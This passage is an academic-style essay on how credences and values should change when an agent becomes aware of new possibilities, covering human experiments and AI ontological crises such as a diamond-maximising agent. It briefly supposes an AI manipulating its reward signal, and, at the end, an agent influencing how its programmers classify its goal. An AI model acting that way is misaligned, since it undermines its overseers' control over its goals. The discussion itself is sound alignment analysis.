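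Replacing them can turn the possible loss into a certain one. Suppose you give "leftist" a credence of 0.2 and scale the others down to 4/15 each, as reverse Bayesianism requires. Your price for each bet is now 80p, so if the bookmaker offers to buy all three back, you will accept £2.40 for bets that cost you £3.

| | Jan is a liberal, centrist or conservative | Jan is a leftist |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep the three bets** | £0 | −£3 |
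| **You sell them after thinking of leftists** | −£0.60 | −£0.60 |

Keeping the old ratios has nothing to do with this loss. Any positive credence in "leftist" brings the combined price of the three bets below £3, however you share out the rest. So if your awareness is certain to expand, you can satisfy the Weak Reflection Principle only by planning to give every new possibility a credence of zero. (Pettigrew illustrates the principle with a refinement, where this problem doesn't arise.)

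Ignoring new possibilities for that reason would be absurd. In Lewis's argument, the bookmaker needs to know only your credences and your plan, which you know as well as she does. Here she must also know that you are about to think of leftists. People who know more than you can often profit from you even if you have done nothing irrational. A catch-all would have helped, though. If you had started with a credence of 0.2 in "something else", you would have paid only £2.40 for the bets.

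### Losing confidence in one's old credences

Gallow's argument uses your old credences to choose your new ones, so it assumes that the old ones still have authority for you. Pettigrew believes that the same evidence often permits more than one set of credences. (People who think the evidence always determines what you should believe don't need a rule that refers to your old credences.) He thinks that your credences have authority only because they are how you currently see the world, and that nothing requires you to keep seeing it that way. Grief, illness or political upheaval can make people reconsider their beliefs. A new idea, such as the thought that the external world might be an illusion, can do the same.

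He suggests that this typically happens when you realise that you would have started with different credences if you had already thought of the new possibility. The effect is usually local. Thinking of leftists may lead you to rethink Jan's politics from scratch, but it won't affect your opinion about how many white rhinos are left. New evidence has this effect less often, because you have usually considered in advance that you might receive it.

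One objection is that if you abandon your credences without new evidence, you are certain to be less accurate than you could have been. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4, and you later switch to 0.8 for no reason. Your total inaccuracy by the squared measure is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 if it rains and 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 if it doesn't. Had you held a credence of 0.6 both times, the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72. Pettigrew accepts this but denies that it makes the switch irrational, because by then you can't change your earlier credence, and staying at 0.4 would be more accurate than switching only if it doesn't rain.

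He concludes that norms constrain our response to awareness growth less often than they constrain our response to evidence, which is close to Steele and Stefánsson's view. His account explains why so many of the counterexamples seem reasonable. But he treats when old credences lose their authority as a psychological matter that no norms govern. So he can't say that someone who changes their mind about rhinos after hearing of leftists has made a mistake, provided their new credences are also permissible. Steele and Stefánsson's test of evidential relevance is at least meant to distinguish that person from the filmgoer who thinks about the cinema owner.

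All six arguments concern credences. Those that mention utility take it as given and use it to determine which credences are best, so they don't support the assumption that an agent's utilities stay the same when her awareness grows.

### Do people keep the old ratios?

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues ran two experiments on how people revise their estimates after a surprise. In the first, 344 participants at two German universities watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each. The participants didn't know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers, and named the lowest price they would accept for a draw from the urn.

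The experimenters then emptied a second urn, which they had kept hidden, into the first. The second urn held 15 balls with a new prize, worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. Participants estimated the probabilities again.

Ideally, the surprise would have come without warning and affected people's earnings immediately, but that might have amounted to deception, so the experimenters gave each feature to different groups. They told some groups that the original urn held exactly two prizes, gave no hint of a change, and based payment for the first selling price on a draw from the original urn. They warned the other groups that new balls might be added, and based payment for that price on a draw from the combined urn.

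Reverse Bayesianism implies that the ratio between the estimates for 80 and 190 tokens should stay the same. The true ratio was 24:36, or about 0.67, before and after. In each of the four groups, the average change in people's ratios was smaller than 0.04. The Bayes factor in the table measures how much better the data fit "no change on average" than the alternative, and Becker and colleagues count anything above 3 as strong evidence.

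| Group | Kept the ratio exactly | Changed it in the commoner direction | Changed it in the other direction | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning, low prize** | 23 | 29 | 23 | 14.8 |
| **No warning, high prize** | 12 | 32 | 31 | 6.6 |
| **Warning, low prize** | 23 | 37 | 33 | 9.7 |
| **Warning, high prize** | 10 | 61 | 29 | 16.4 |

In the last group, significantly more people changed the ratio in one direction than in the other, but most changes were very small. Participants' average estimates for the old prizes fell by 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points, while the true probabilities fell by 8 and 12, so participants had not simply repeated their first answers. Their scores on a reasoning test made no detectable difference to how closely they kept to the rule.

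The rule therefore describes the average participant well, but only about a fifth of individuals kept their ratio exactly. The setting was also very favourable to the rule, because participants saw that nobody had removed any old balls. Anyone who understood what had happened had a decisive reason to keep the ratio. Becker and colleagues chose this design partly because it makes the rule a requirement of rationality. The design therefore can't show what people do when a new possibility seems to favour one old possibility over another, as it does for the filmgoer. The experiment also tested only expansion, and everyone could have imagined a prize of 375 tokens, even if few did.

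Few participants left room for the unknown. Their estimates didn't have to add up to 100 percent, but 327 of the 344 participants gave estimates that did before the surprise, including almost everyone who had been warned about new balls. After the surprise, 284 did. This suggests that most people had no catch-all, though people asked about two prizes may also be inclined to divide the whole 100 percent between them. Participants who had been warned also asked for more tokens to give up a draw from the original urn, about 137 on average compared with 110 for the others. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, but they caution that people tend to ask higher prices for any very uncertain prospect.

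The second experiment measured people's expectations of the unknown directly. Its pre-registration, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of dynamic new information*, states the aim of finding out when people stop expecting something new. At the University of Warwick, 174 participants each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. Each urn held 100 marbles in two to four colours. Participants knew the total but not which colours the urn contained. After every draw, they estimated the number of marbles of each colour they had seen and the total number in colours they had not. The experimenters had planned for 300 participants, but the pandemic prevented this.

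They compared people's ratios just before and just after a new colour appeared. Two of their nine tests showed a significant change, but neither remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The Bayes factors were above 3 in seven of the nine. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because participants could press a button to re-enter their last estimate. When a third colour appeared in the final urn, 78 of 173 people kept their ratio exactly, but 44 of those 78 had changed neither estimate.

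Participants expected fewer new colours as they drew more marbles, though about a third still expected some after 30 draws. Becker and colleagues reported in a 2023 presentation that when a new colour appeared, participants tended to give that colour and the remaining unknown ones a higher total probability than they had just given to all unknown colours. Psychologists call this unpacking, because people give a possibility more weight when they see it broken down into its parts. Someone who has a catch-all and follows Awareness Rigidity would keep the total the same. But drawing a marble of a new colour is evidence that the colour is fairly common, which could justify some of the increase.

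The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds a case in which the regime may change and the old relationships may no longer hold. Participants then "eventually overhaul their model of the old world", so people don't always keep their old ratios. This fits the view that the rule holds only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. It also fits Bradley's view, if people overhaul their beliefs because they have gathered evidence that the regime has changed.

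### Does unawareness change attitudes to risk?

Experiments can also test Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences by measuring how willing people are to take risks after they face lotteries with hidden outcomes.

Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, ran such an experiment with 508 participants at Maastricht University. In each of 16 rounds, participants chose between a sure sum and a lottery with seven possible outcomes, which ranged from losing €20 to winning €14 and included a Twix chocolate bar. The three main groups received different information:

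- The risk group (104 people) saw every outcome and its probability.
- The ambiguity group (100) saw every outcome but no probabilities.
- The unawareness group (106) saw no probabilities and at first only the four best sums of money. They knew that the list might be incomplete, and discovered the other outcomes when they drew them or when the experimenters revealed them in later rounds.

Everyone then made the same 16 choices between sure sums and two-outcome lotteries with known probabilities. The unawareness group chose the high-variance lotteries significantly less often than the ambiguity group, which chose them significantly less often than the risk group. The effect did not fade over the 16 rounds.

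Mengel and colleagues found the same effect in a further group of 85 people for whom the hidden €20 loss was a €20 gain, so bad surprises did not cause it. Another 81 people, who saw full information about a lottery with a much higher variance, behaved like the original risk group, so the effect did not arise merely because the first lottery seemed riskier to people who knew less about it.

Ma and Schipper were inspired by this experiment and expected to find a similar effect, but didn't. Their 437 participants at the University of California, Davis, chose between a lottery and various sure payments in three phases. The lottery in the first and third phases was the same, with prizes from $0 to $21, so the experimenters could compare each person's attitude to it before and after. Only the second phase differed between groups:

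- 108 people saw the whole lottery.
- 82 saw three of its five prizes, with no hint that there were others.
- 81 knew that two prizes were hidden.
- 86 knew that some were hidden, but not how many.
- 80 saw all the prizes but not all of their likelihoods.

Ma and Schipper concealed some prizes without lying by saying only how many times as likely one disclosed prize was as another. Stating the probabilities themselves would have revealed that prizes were missing, because they wouldn't have added up to 1.

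The experimenters estimated the sure payment each person considered as good as the lottery. With all participants included, no group differed significantly from the fully informed one, and the estimated effects were at most about 32 cents. For people who had no hint of hidden prizes, the estimate was 4 cents with a standard error of 26, so the data are compatible with a real effect of 50 cents in either direction. Many participants also chose inconsistently, for example by refusing one sure payment and accepting a smaller one. Only about a third were consistent in both the first and third phases. Among these, the group with missing likelihoods changed significantly compared with the fully informed group, by about 50 cents, but none of the groups with hidden prizes did.

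Ma and Schipper suspect that the design of the earlier experiment produced its result. People who had just faced a lottery with seven outcomes, some of them hidden, might have wondered whether the two-outcome lotteries had hidden outcomes too. Their beliefs would then have made them cautious, without any change in their attitude to risk. However, Mengel and colleagues had explicitly told participants that there were no other outcomes. Ma and Schipper's explanation also doesn't easily account for why the ambiguity group became more cautious than the risk group, since the experimenters hadn't hidden any outcomes from the ambiguity group. But neither of the groups that became more cautious had been told the probabilities, so a general distrust of the experimenters' figures could still partly explain the result.

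Ma and Schipper describe their own test as weak. It used a single lottery, and a hidden cash prize is a minor discovery compared with the war and financial crises that seem to have made people more cautious outside the laboratory. Neither experiment tests the axiom exactly, because the experimenters hid outcomes in one lottery and measured people's attitudes with another. If Mengel and colleagues' effect reflects a change in attitudes to risk, it counts against Karni and Vierø's derivation from expected utility, but not against the rule for credences, which a person can follow while becoming more cautious. Since all the outcomes were sums of money or chocolate, neither result bears on whether a new distinction can change what someone values, as it did for the filmgoer who began to think about language.

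## Preserving an AI's values when its world model gains concepts

Programmers who give an artificial agent a goal have to express it in terms the agent can represent. If the agent later adopts a better model of the world, the goal may refer to things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or objects an agent uses to model its environment. In one of his examples, an agent wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer work out how good a state is.

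Designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, tries to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that programmers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

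### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. Such a model has a matrix Tˣ for each action x, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. They must have the same actions and observations. The agent has a utility U for every state of O₀, and de Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The new utility of a state s is then an average of old utilities:

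U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over all states t of O₀.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should do so approximately. He therefore adds a second map in the other direction, φ⁻¹ (which need not be a true inverse), and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. A state and its translation should also lead to similar observations.

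To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they come apart. If D(P ‖ Q) is the sum of the divergences between the columns of two matrices, the maps should minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each, which would treat an observation as if it were a state.)

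He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It often got stuck on inferior solutions, but the best of ten runs gave this map:

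| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| **1 (left end)** | 1 (left end) |
| **2** | 2 |
| **3** | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each |
| **4** | 3 |
| **5 (right end)** | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other location has 0, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end.

This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has succeeded. Suppose instead that the four old locations had utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The five new ones would have about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. The two middle steps are now each worth half as much as the outer ones, although a longer corridor gives the agent no reason to value the steps differently.

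Relying only on structure can also mix up states that the agent values differently. Suppose the old model has one state in which a sealed vault contains a diamond and another in which it contains an imitation, and the agent can neither open the vault nor see inside. The two states behave identically, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't, even if the agent cares a great deal about the difference.

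De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't tractable for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors, when the models are continuous, or when they divide time differently.

### A diamond maximiser with outdated physics

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, since we can measure the amount of diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

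Suppose programmers who know only the physics of 1900 build an agent to maximise diamond, and it considers only universes made of classical atoms. None of its hypotheses describes our universe directly. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that fits is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's camera. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what this would lead it to do in ours.

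Common sense suggests that the agent should instead conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and count atoms of that kind. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem and reported no known candidate formula for solving it, though de Blanc's map is arguably a candidate for small models.

Neither Arbital nor de Blanc applies reverse Bayesianism or Bradley's rule for desires to this agent, so the three cases below illustrate the rules with invented numbers. The agent is about to open a seam of rock that it thinks contains either diamond or quartz. It has a credence of 0.4 in diamond, with a desirability of 6, and a credence of 0.6 in quartz, with a desirability of −4. The credence-weighted average desirability is zero, and diamond is 10 more desirable than quartz.

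### Isotopes

First, the agent learns that carbon atoms can have different numbers of neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more than ordinary carbon and slowly decays into nitrogen. The agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that any diamond in the seam consists of carbon-14.

If "diamond" now stands for both kinds, the change is a refinement. The belief rule keeps the total credence in diamond at 0.4, and the desire rule requires the values of the two kinds to average 6. Neither rule determines whether carbon-14 diamond is as good as ordinary diamond.

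| | Credence | Carbon-14 counts fully | Carbon-14 doesn't count, desire rule obeyed | Carbon-14 doesn't count, desire rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary diamond** | 0.3 | 6 | 9.33 | 7 |
| **Carbon-14 diamond** | 0.1 | 6 | −4 | −3 |
| **Quartz** | 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −3 |

An agent that considers carbon-14 diamond no better than quartz can obey the rule only by increasing the gap in value between ordinary diamond and quartz from 10 to 13.33, but learning about neutrons gives it no reason to do that. In the last column the gap stays at 10, which seems more faithful to the original goal. As with the Stonehenge coins, keeping the gap at 10 requires one successor of "diamond" for belief and another for desire, which a single embedding doesn't allow.

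Arbital argues that deciding whether carbon-14 counts is a value judgement, and compares it to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds. When we learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them, the facts about their brains don't settle how much chimpanzees matter.

Under de Blanc's method, the answer to the carbon-14 question depends on whether the two kinds of diamond look and behave alike to the agent. If they do, both map to "diamond" and both get a utility of 6. More generally, new states that map to the same old state all get the same value, so the distinction between them can't matter to the agent. Bradley's rule is more flexible because it constrains only their average value.

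### A new kind of matter

Next, the agent discovers that the seam might contain a crystal made of particles that aren't atoms, arranged in the same pattern as diamond. It gives this a credence of 0.2. Suppose carbon-14 counts fully, so diamond was worth 6 and quartz −4 before the discovery.

If the old propositions keep only the possibilities the agent originally had in mind, this is an expansion. The odds of diamond to quartz stay at 2:3, and diamond remains better than quartz by 10. The agent can assign any value to the new crystal.

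| | Credence | New crystal as good as quartz | New crystal as good as diamond | New crystal better than diamond by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diamond** | 0.32 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| **Quartz** | 0.48 | −3.2 | −5.2 | −7.2 |
| **New crystal** | 0.2 | −3.2 | 4.8 | 12.8 |

All three agents obey both rules. The last one still prefers diamond to quartz exactly as much as before, but it would convert diamond into the new crystal if it could. The rules preserve the agent's old preferences but don't ensure that it keeps making diamond once it has thought of something else to make.

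De Blanc's method prevents this, because every new utility is an average of old ones. If the new crystal maps to diamond with a probability of 0.7 and to quartz with a probability of 0.3, its utility is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3. Nothing the agent discovers can have a higher utility than the best state in its original model. That would reassure someone who really wanted diamond, but an agent meant to help people could then never recognise a discovery, such as a new kind of medicine, as better than anything its programmers had thought of.

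The choice of embedding matters here as it did for the singer in the shower. If the successor of "quartz" is "not diamond", all of the new crystal's credence comes from quartz, leaving diamond and quartz at 0.4 each. If the new crystal is as good as diamond, at 6, quartz has to fall to −9 to keep the average for "not diamond" at −4, and the gap between diamond and quartz grows to 15.

### Atoms that aren't basic

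Finally, the agent adopts a new physics in which atoms are patterns in something more fundamental. Two embeddings are available:

- "Diamond" could become "diamond, whatever its atoms consist of". The old tautology then becomes the new one, and diamond keeps its credence of 0.4 and its desirability of 6. This is the common-sense response.
- "Diamond" could become "diamond made of basic atoms". The old tautology then becomes "atoms are basic", which the agent now considers very unlikely.

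Suppose the agent uses the second embedding and has a credence of 0.001 that atoms are basic. The rules require a credence of 0.0004 in basic diamond and 0.0006 in basic quartz, with the usual gap of 10 between their values. They barely constrain the agent's attitudes to the other 99.9 percent of its possibilities. If it values all of those equally, its choices will depend only on the remaining 0.1 percent. Arbital's agent behaves essentially this way, and it obeys both rules. If the agent is certain that atoms aren't basic, the rules require nothing, because they concern its attitudes conditional on atoms being basic, which then has a probability of zero.

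The common-sense embedding isn't fully determined either. Two atoms were either bonded or not in the old model, but in the new one they share electrons to different degrees. The agent therefore has to decide how much sharing counts as a bond, and each threshold gives a different embedding. Suppose one stone has 100 carbon atoms with bonds at 95 percent of full strength, and another has 120 with bonds at 80 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, only the first stone is diamond, so an agent that wants more diamond prefers it. With a threshold of 70 percent, both are diamond, and the agent prefers the second because it contains more.

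In some cases no suitable embedding exists. Classical physics lets us treat two identical carbon atoms, a and b, as distinct individuals, so "a is on the left and b is on the right" and "b is on the left and a is on the right" are incompatible possibilities. In quantum mechanics, swapping two identical atoms doesn't produce a different state. An embedding has to send incompatible propositions to incompatible propositions, but quantum mechanics has only one proposition about this arrangement. We could send one of the old propositions to something unrelated, such as a claim about the weather, but that would not preserve what the agent cared about.

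This doesn't harm an agent that only counts bonds, because it valued the two old possibilities equally and can merge them before translating them. But an agent that wanted atom a on the left has lost the object of its preference, since nothing in the world corresponds to the difference it cared about. De Blanc's method would still assign the new state a utility, because φ need not be an embedding. If the old states had utilities of 6 and −4, and each stayed as it was whatever the agent did, the method would divide the new state evenly between them and give it a utility of 1.

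### Concepts that are guaranteed to translate

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when one model's concepts must have counterparts in another. It considers two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. The paper divides the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent's variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent given its value. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

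Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable on their own. They call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can measure it in any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, learning the details of one chunk doesn't help us predict those of another.

The proof is short. If each part alone determines Alice's variable, then her variable is something the two parts have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable. If Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases, each part alone determines it. A version of the theorem also holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

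We can apply this to the diamond maximiser by treating its old physics as Alice's model and its new physics as Bob's. Crystal structure is a promising candidate for a natural latent, because a small piece of a diamond shows the same lattice as any other piece. If it is one, the new physics must determine whether a stone is diamond, even if it has no basic category for atoms. The two theories can disagree about other experiments as long as they agree on the relevant observations.

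A function from new states to old ones also gives us an embedding, which sends each old proposition to the set of new states that the function maps into it. The old tautology then becomes the new one. So the theorem can support the common-sense response to new physics, but it doesn't cover the new crystal, which leads to observations that the old model ruled out. Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents don't always exist. Where one does, the theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that the agent will find it or that the programmers' goal depends only on that latent.

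*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a related definition. It represents an ontology as a function that assigns a list of numerical features to each course of events. A linear ontology translation is a linear function that calculates one ontology's features from another's. For example, the old feature "number of carbon atoms in diamond" is the sum of two new features, the number of ordinary carbon atoms and the number of carbon-14 atoms. If the old goal gave one point for each carbon atom, the translated goal gives one point for each atom of either kind. Here too, the translation depends on an assumption about whether carbon-14 counts.

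As evidence that different minds tend to arrive at similar concepts, Wentworth and Lorell note that children learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can interpret. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that an agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method to find programmers under a new theory of physics. On this view, the crisis arises largely from writing a model by hand and defining diamond within it. This is a good reply to the case of the outdated physicists, but an agent that learned the concept of diamond from ordinary diamonds would still have to decide what to do about carbon-14.

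### Extending concepts beyond their examples

Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues treat ontological crises as the extreme case of a more common problem. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) call it "model splintering" when features or concepts shift as the world changes, and "value splintering" when this also makes a goal unclear. They argue that AI alignment requires concept extrapolation, the ability to extend a concept or goal safely from the context where it was defined to a more general one.

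In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong describes a continuum from questions with obvious answers, such as whether a car is still a car after someone paints it a new colour, to extreme changes of ontology, where he says it is "really not clear what to do". The introduction to his series of posts, *Concept Extrapolation*, gives the example of defining human beings in terms of quantum fields. It adds that an agent can't avoid extrapolating, because training data is always insufficient, and that people can extrapolate to some degree.

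The continuum suggests that researchers can study the problem before any AI system discovers new physics. Arbital similarly argues that a realistic agent would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings when designing it and atoms when doing chemistry. Such an agent might find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it learned anything new about what diamond is. But concept extrapolation is largely a name for the ability an agent needs. It doesn't determine which extension of "diamond" is correct, and we need to know that to choose an embedding for the rules to use.

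The agent's own actions can also change what a value means. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly in the situations that an AI system creates. For example, once millions of people write with AI, honesty raises questions about authorship that hardly arose when the programmers encoded the value. The argument is plausible for honesty, fairness and consent, but it is too strong as a claim about all values, since an agent could fill the world with diamond without changing what diamond is.

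### Reconsidering earlier commitments

*Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses when an agent that has committed to a plan should reconsider it after discovering a new possibility. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen at the start, even if later observations make another action look better. This can help it in negotiations, because others know that it won't back down. It also gives agents a reason to commit early, before they have thought of everything relevant.

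The post's example is a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but can predict her plan perfectly. If she plans to dare whatever happens, a normal opponent will swerve. At first she is unaware that her opponent might be "crazy" and dare regardless. Then she sees her opponent dare, and the possibility occurs to her. Here are some invented payoffs for Alice, who will dare if her opponent swerves:

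| Alice's plan if her opponent dares | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Average, if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 1 (the opponent swerves) | −5 (they crash) | −2 |
| **Swerve** | −1 (the opponent dares) | −1 (the opponent dares) | −1 |

A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its original plan. An open-minded agent works out the prior it should have had at the start, given what it is now aware of. It then considers only the plans that fit what it has already done and follows the one that is best under that prior. With these payoffs, Alice should swerve if her revised prior puts the probability of a crazy opponent above one third.

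A normal opponent can exploit this by daring, which makes Alice aware of crazy opponents, so she swerves. The post defines a more cautious agent, which keeps its old plan whenever revising it would make it exploitable. But the post shows that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the plan that is best by its revised prior. It favors following that plan, on the grounds that Alice would have made the same choice if she had been fully aware from the start.

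One commenter objects that agents might then race to make each other aware of alarming possibilities. The reply is that other agents could influence Alice only by drawing her attention to things she would have wanted to consider anyway. This is reassuring only if she has a good way to set the revised prior. The post mentions reverse Bayesianism as a possible constraint and notes the objections to it, but it would not help here even if it were correct. Alice had thought of only one type of opponent, so she has no old odds between types to preserve, and the rule does not determine the probability of a crazy opponent. If she gave every new type the same probability as the old one, her opponents could benefit just by suggesting more types.

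The post leaves open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. The diamond maximiser shows why this is harder than being open-minded about beliefs. Alice can ask what prior she should have had, and may have general principles for setting one. If the diamond maximiser asks what values it should have had about carbon-14, it can consult only its programmers or its present values, which don't yet cover the question.

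### Agents that are part of their world

How an agent handles such questions depends partly on whether it can represent itself. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) compares the frameworks of Savage and of Jeffrey and Bolker for an agent that is part of the world it models. It proposes two requirements, richness and austerity. Richness means the agent can have attitudes to every proposition it can entertain, including those about itself. Austerity means the agent doesn't have to rank things it considers impossible.

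They argue that Savage's framework fails on two counts, because the agent has no probabilities for its own acts and must rank even absurd ones, such as an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework does better on both.

Both requirements have consequences for awareness growth, though Herrmann and colleagues don't discuss it. Under austerity, if an agent is certain that atoms are basic, its algebra leaves out the possibility that they aren't. If the agent changes its mind, its algebra has to grow, even though the idea is not new to it. We would then need an embedding for an ordinary change of opinion as well as for a new concept.

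Richness allows the agent to have desires about how its own goal will be interpreted. Suppose the diamond maximiser wants to make as much as possible of whatever its programmers classify as diamond, and it can make either 10 tonnes of ordinary diamond or 100 tonnes of the new crystal. It would then prefer the programmers to count the crystal as diamond, and would have a reason to influence their decision. Arbital suggests that the agent ask the programmers to resolve ambiguities, but notes that it would also have to find the programmers in its new ontology. One of Arbital's research goals is therefore an agent that treats the boundaries of its categories as historical facts, which its actions can't change. The diamond maximiser would then try to find out what its programmers meant by "diamond" when they built it. But if they had never heard of isotopes, they may not have meant anything definite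 about carbon-14.
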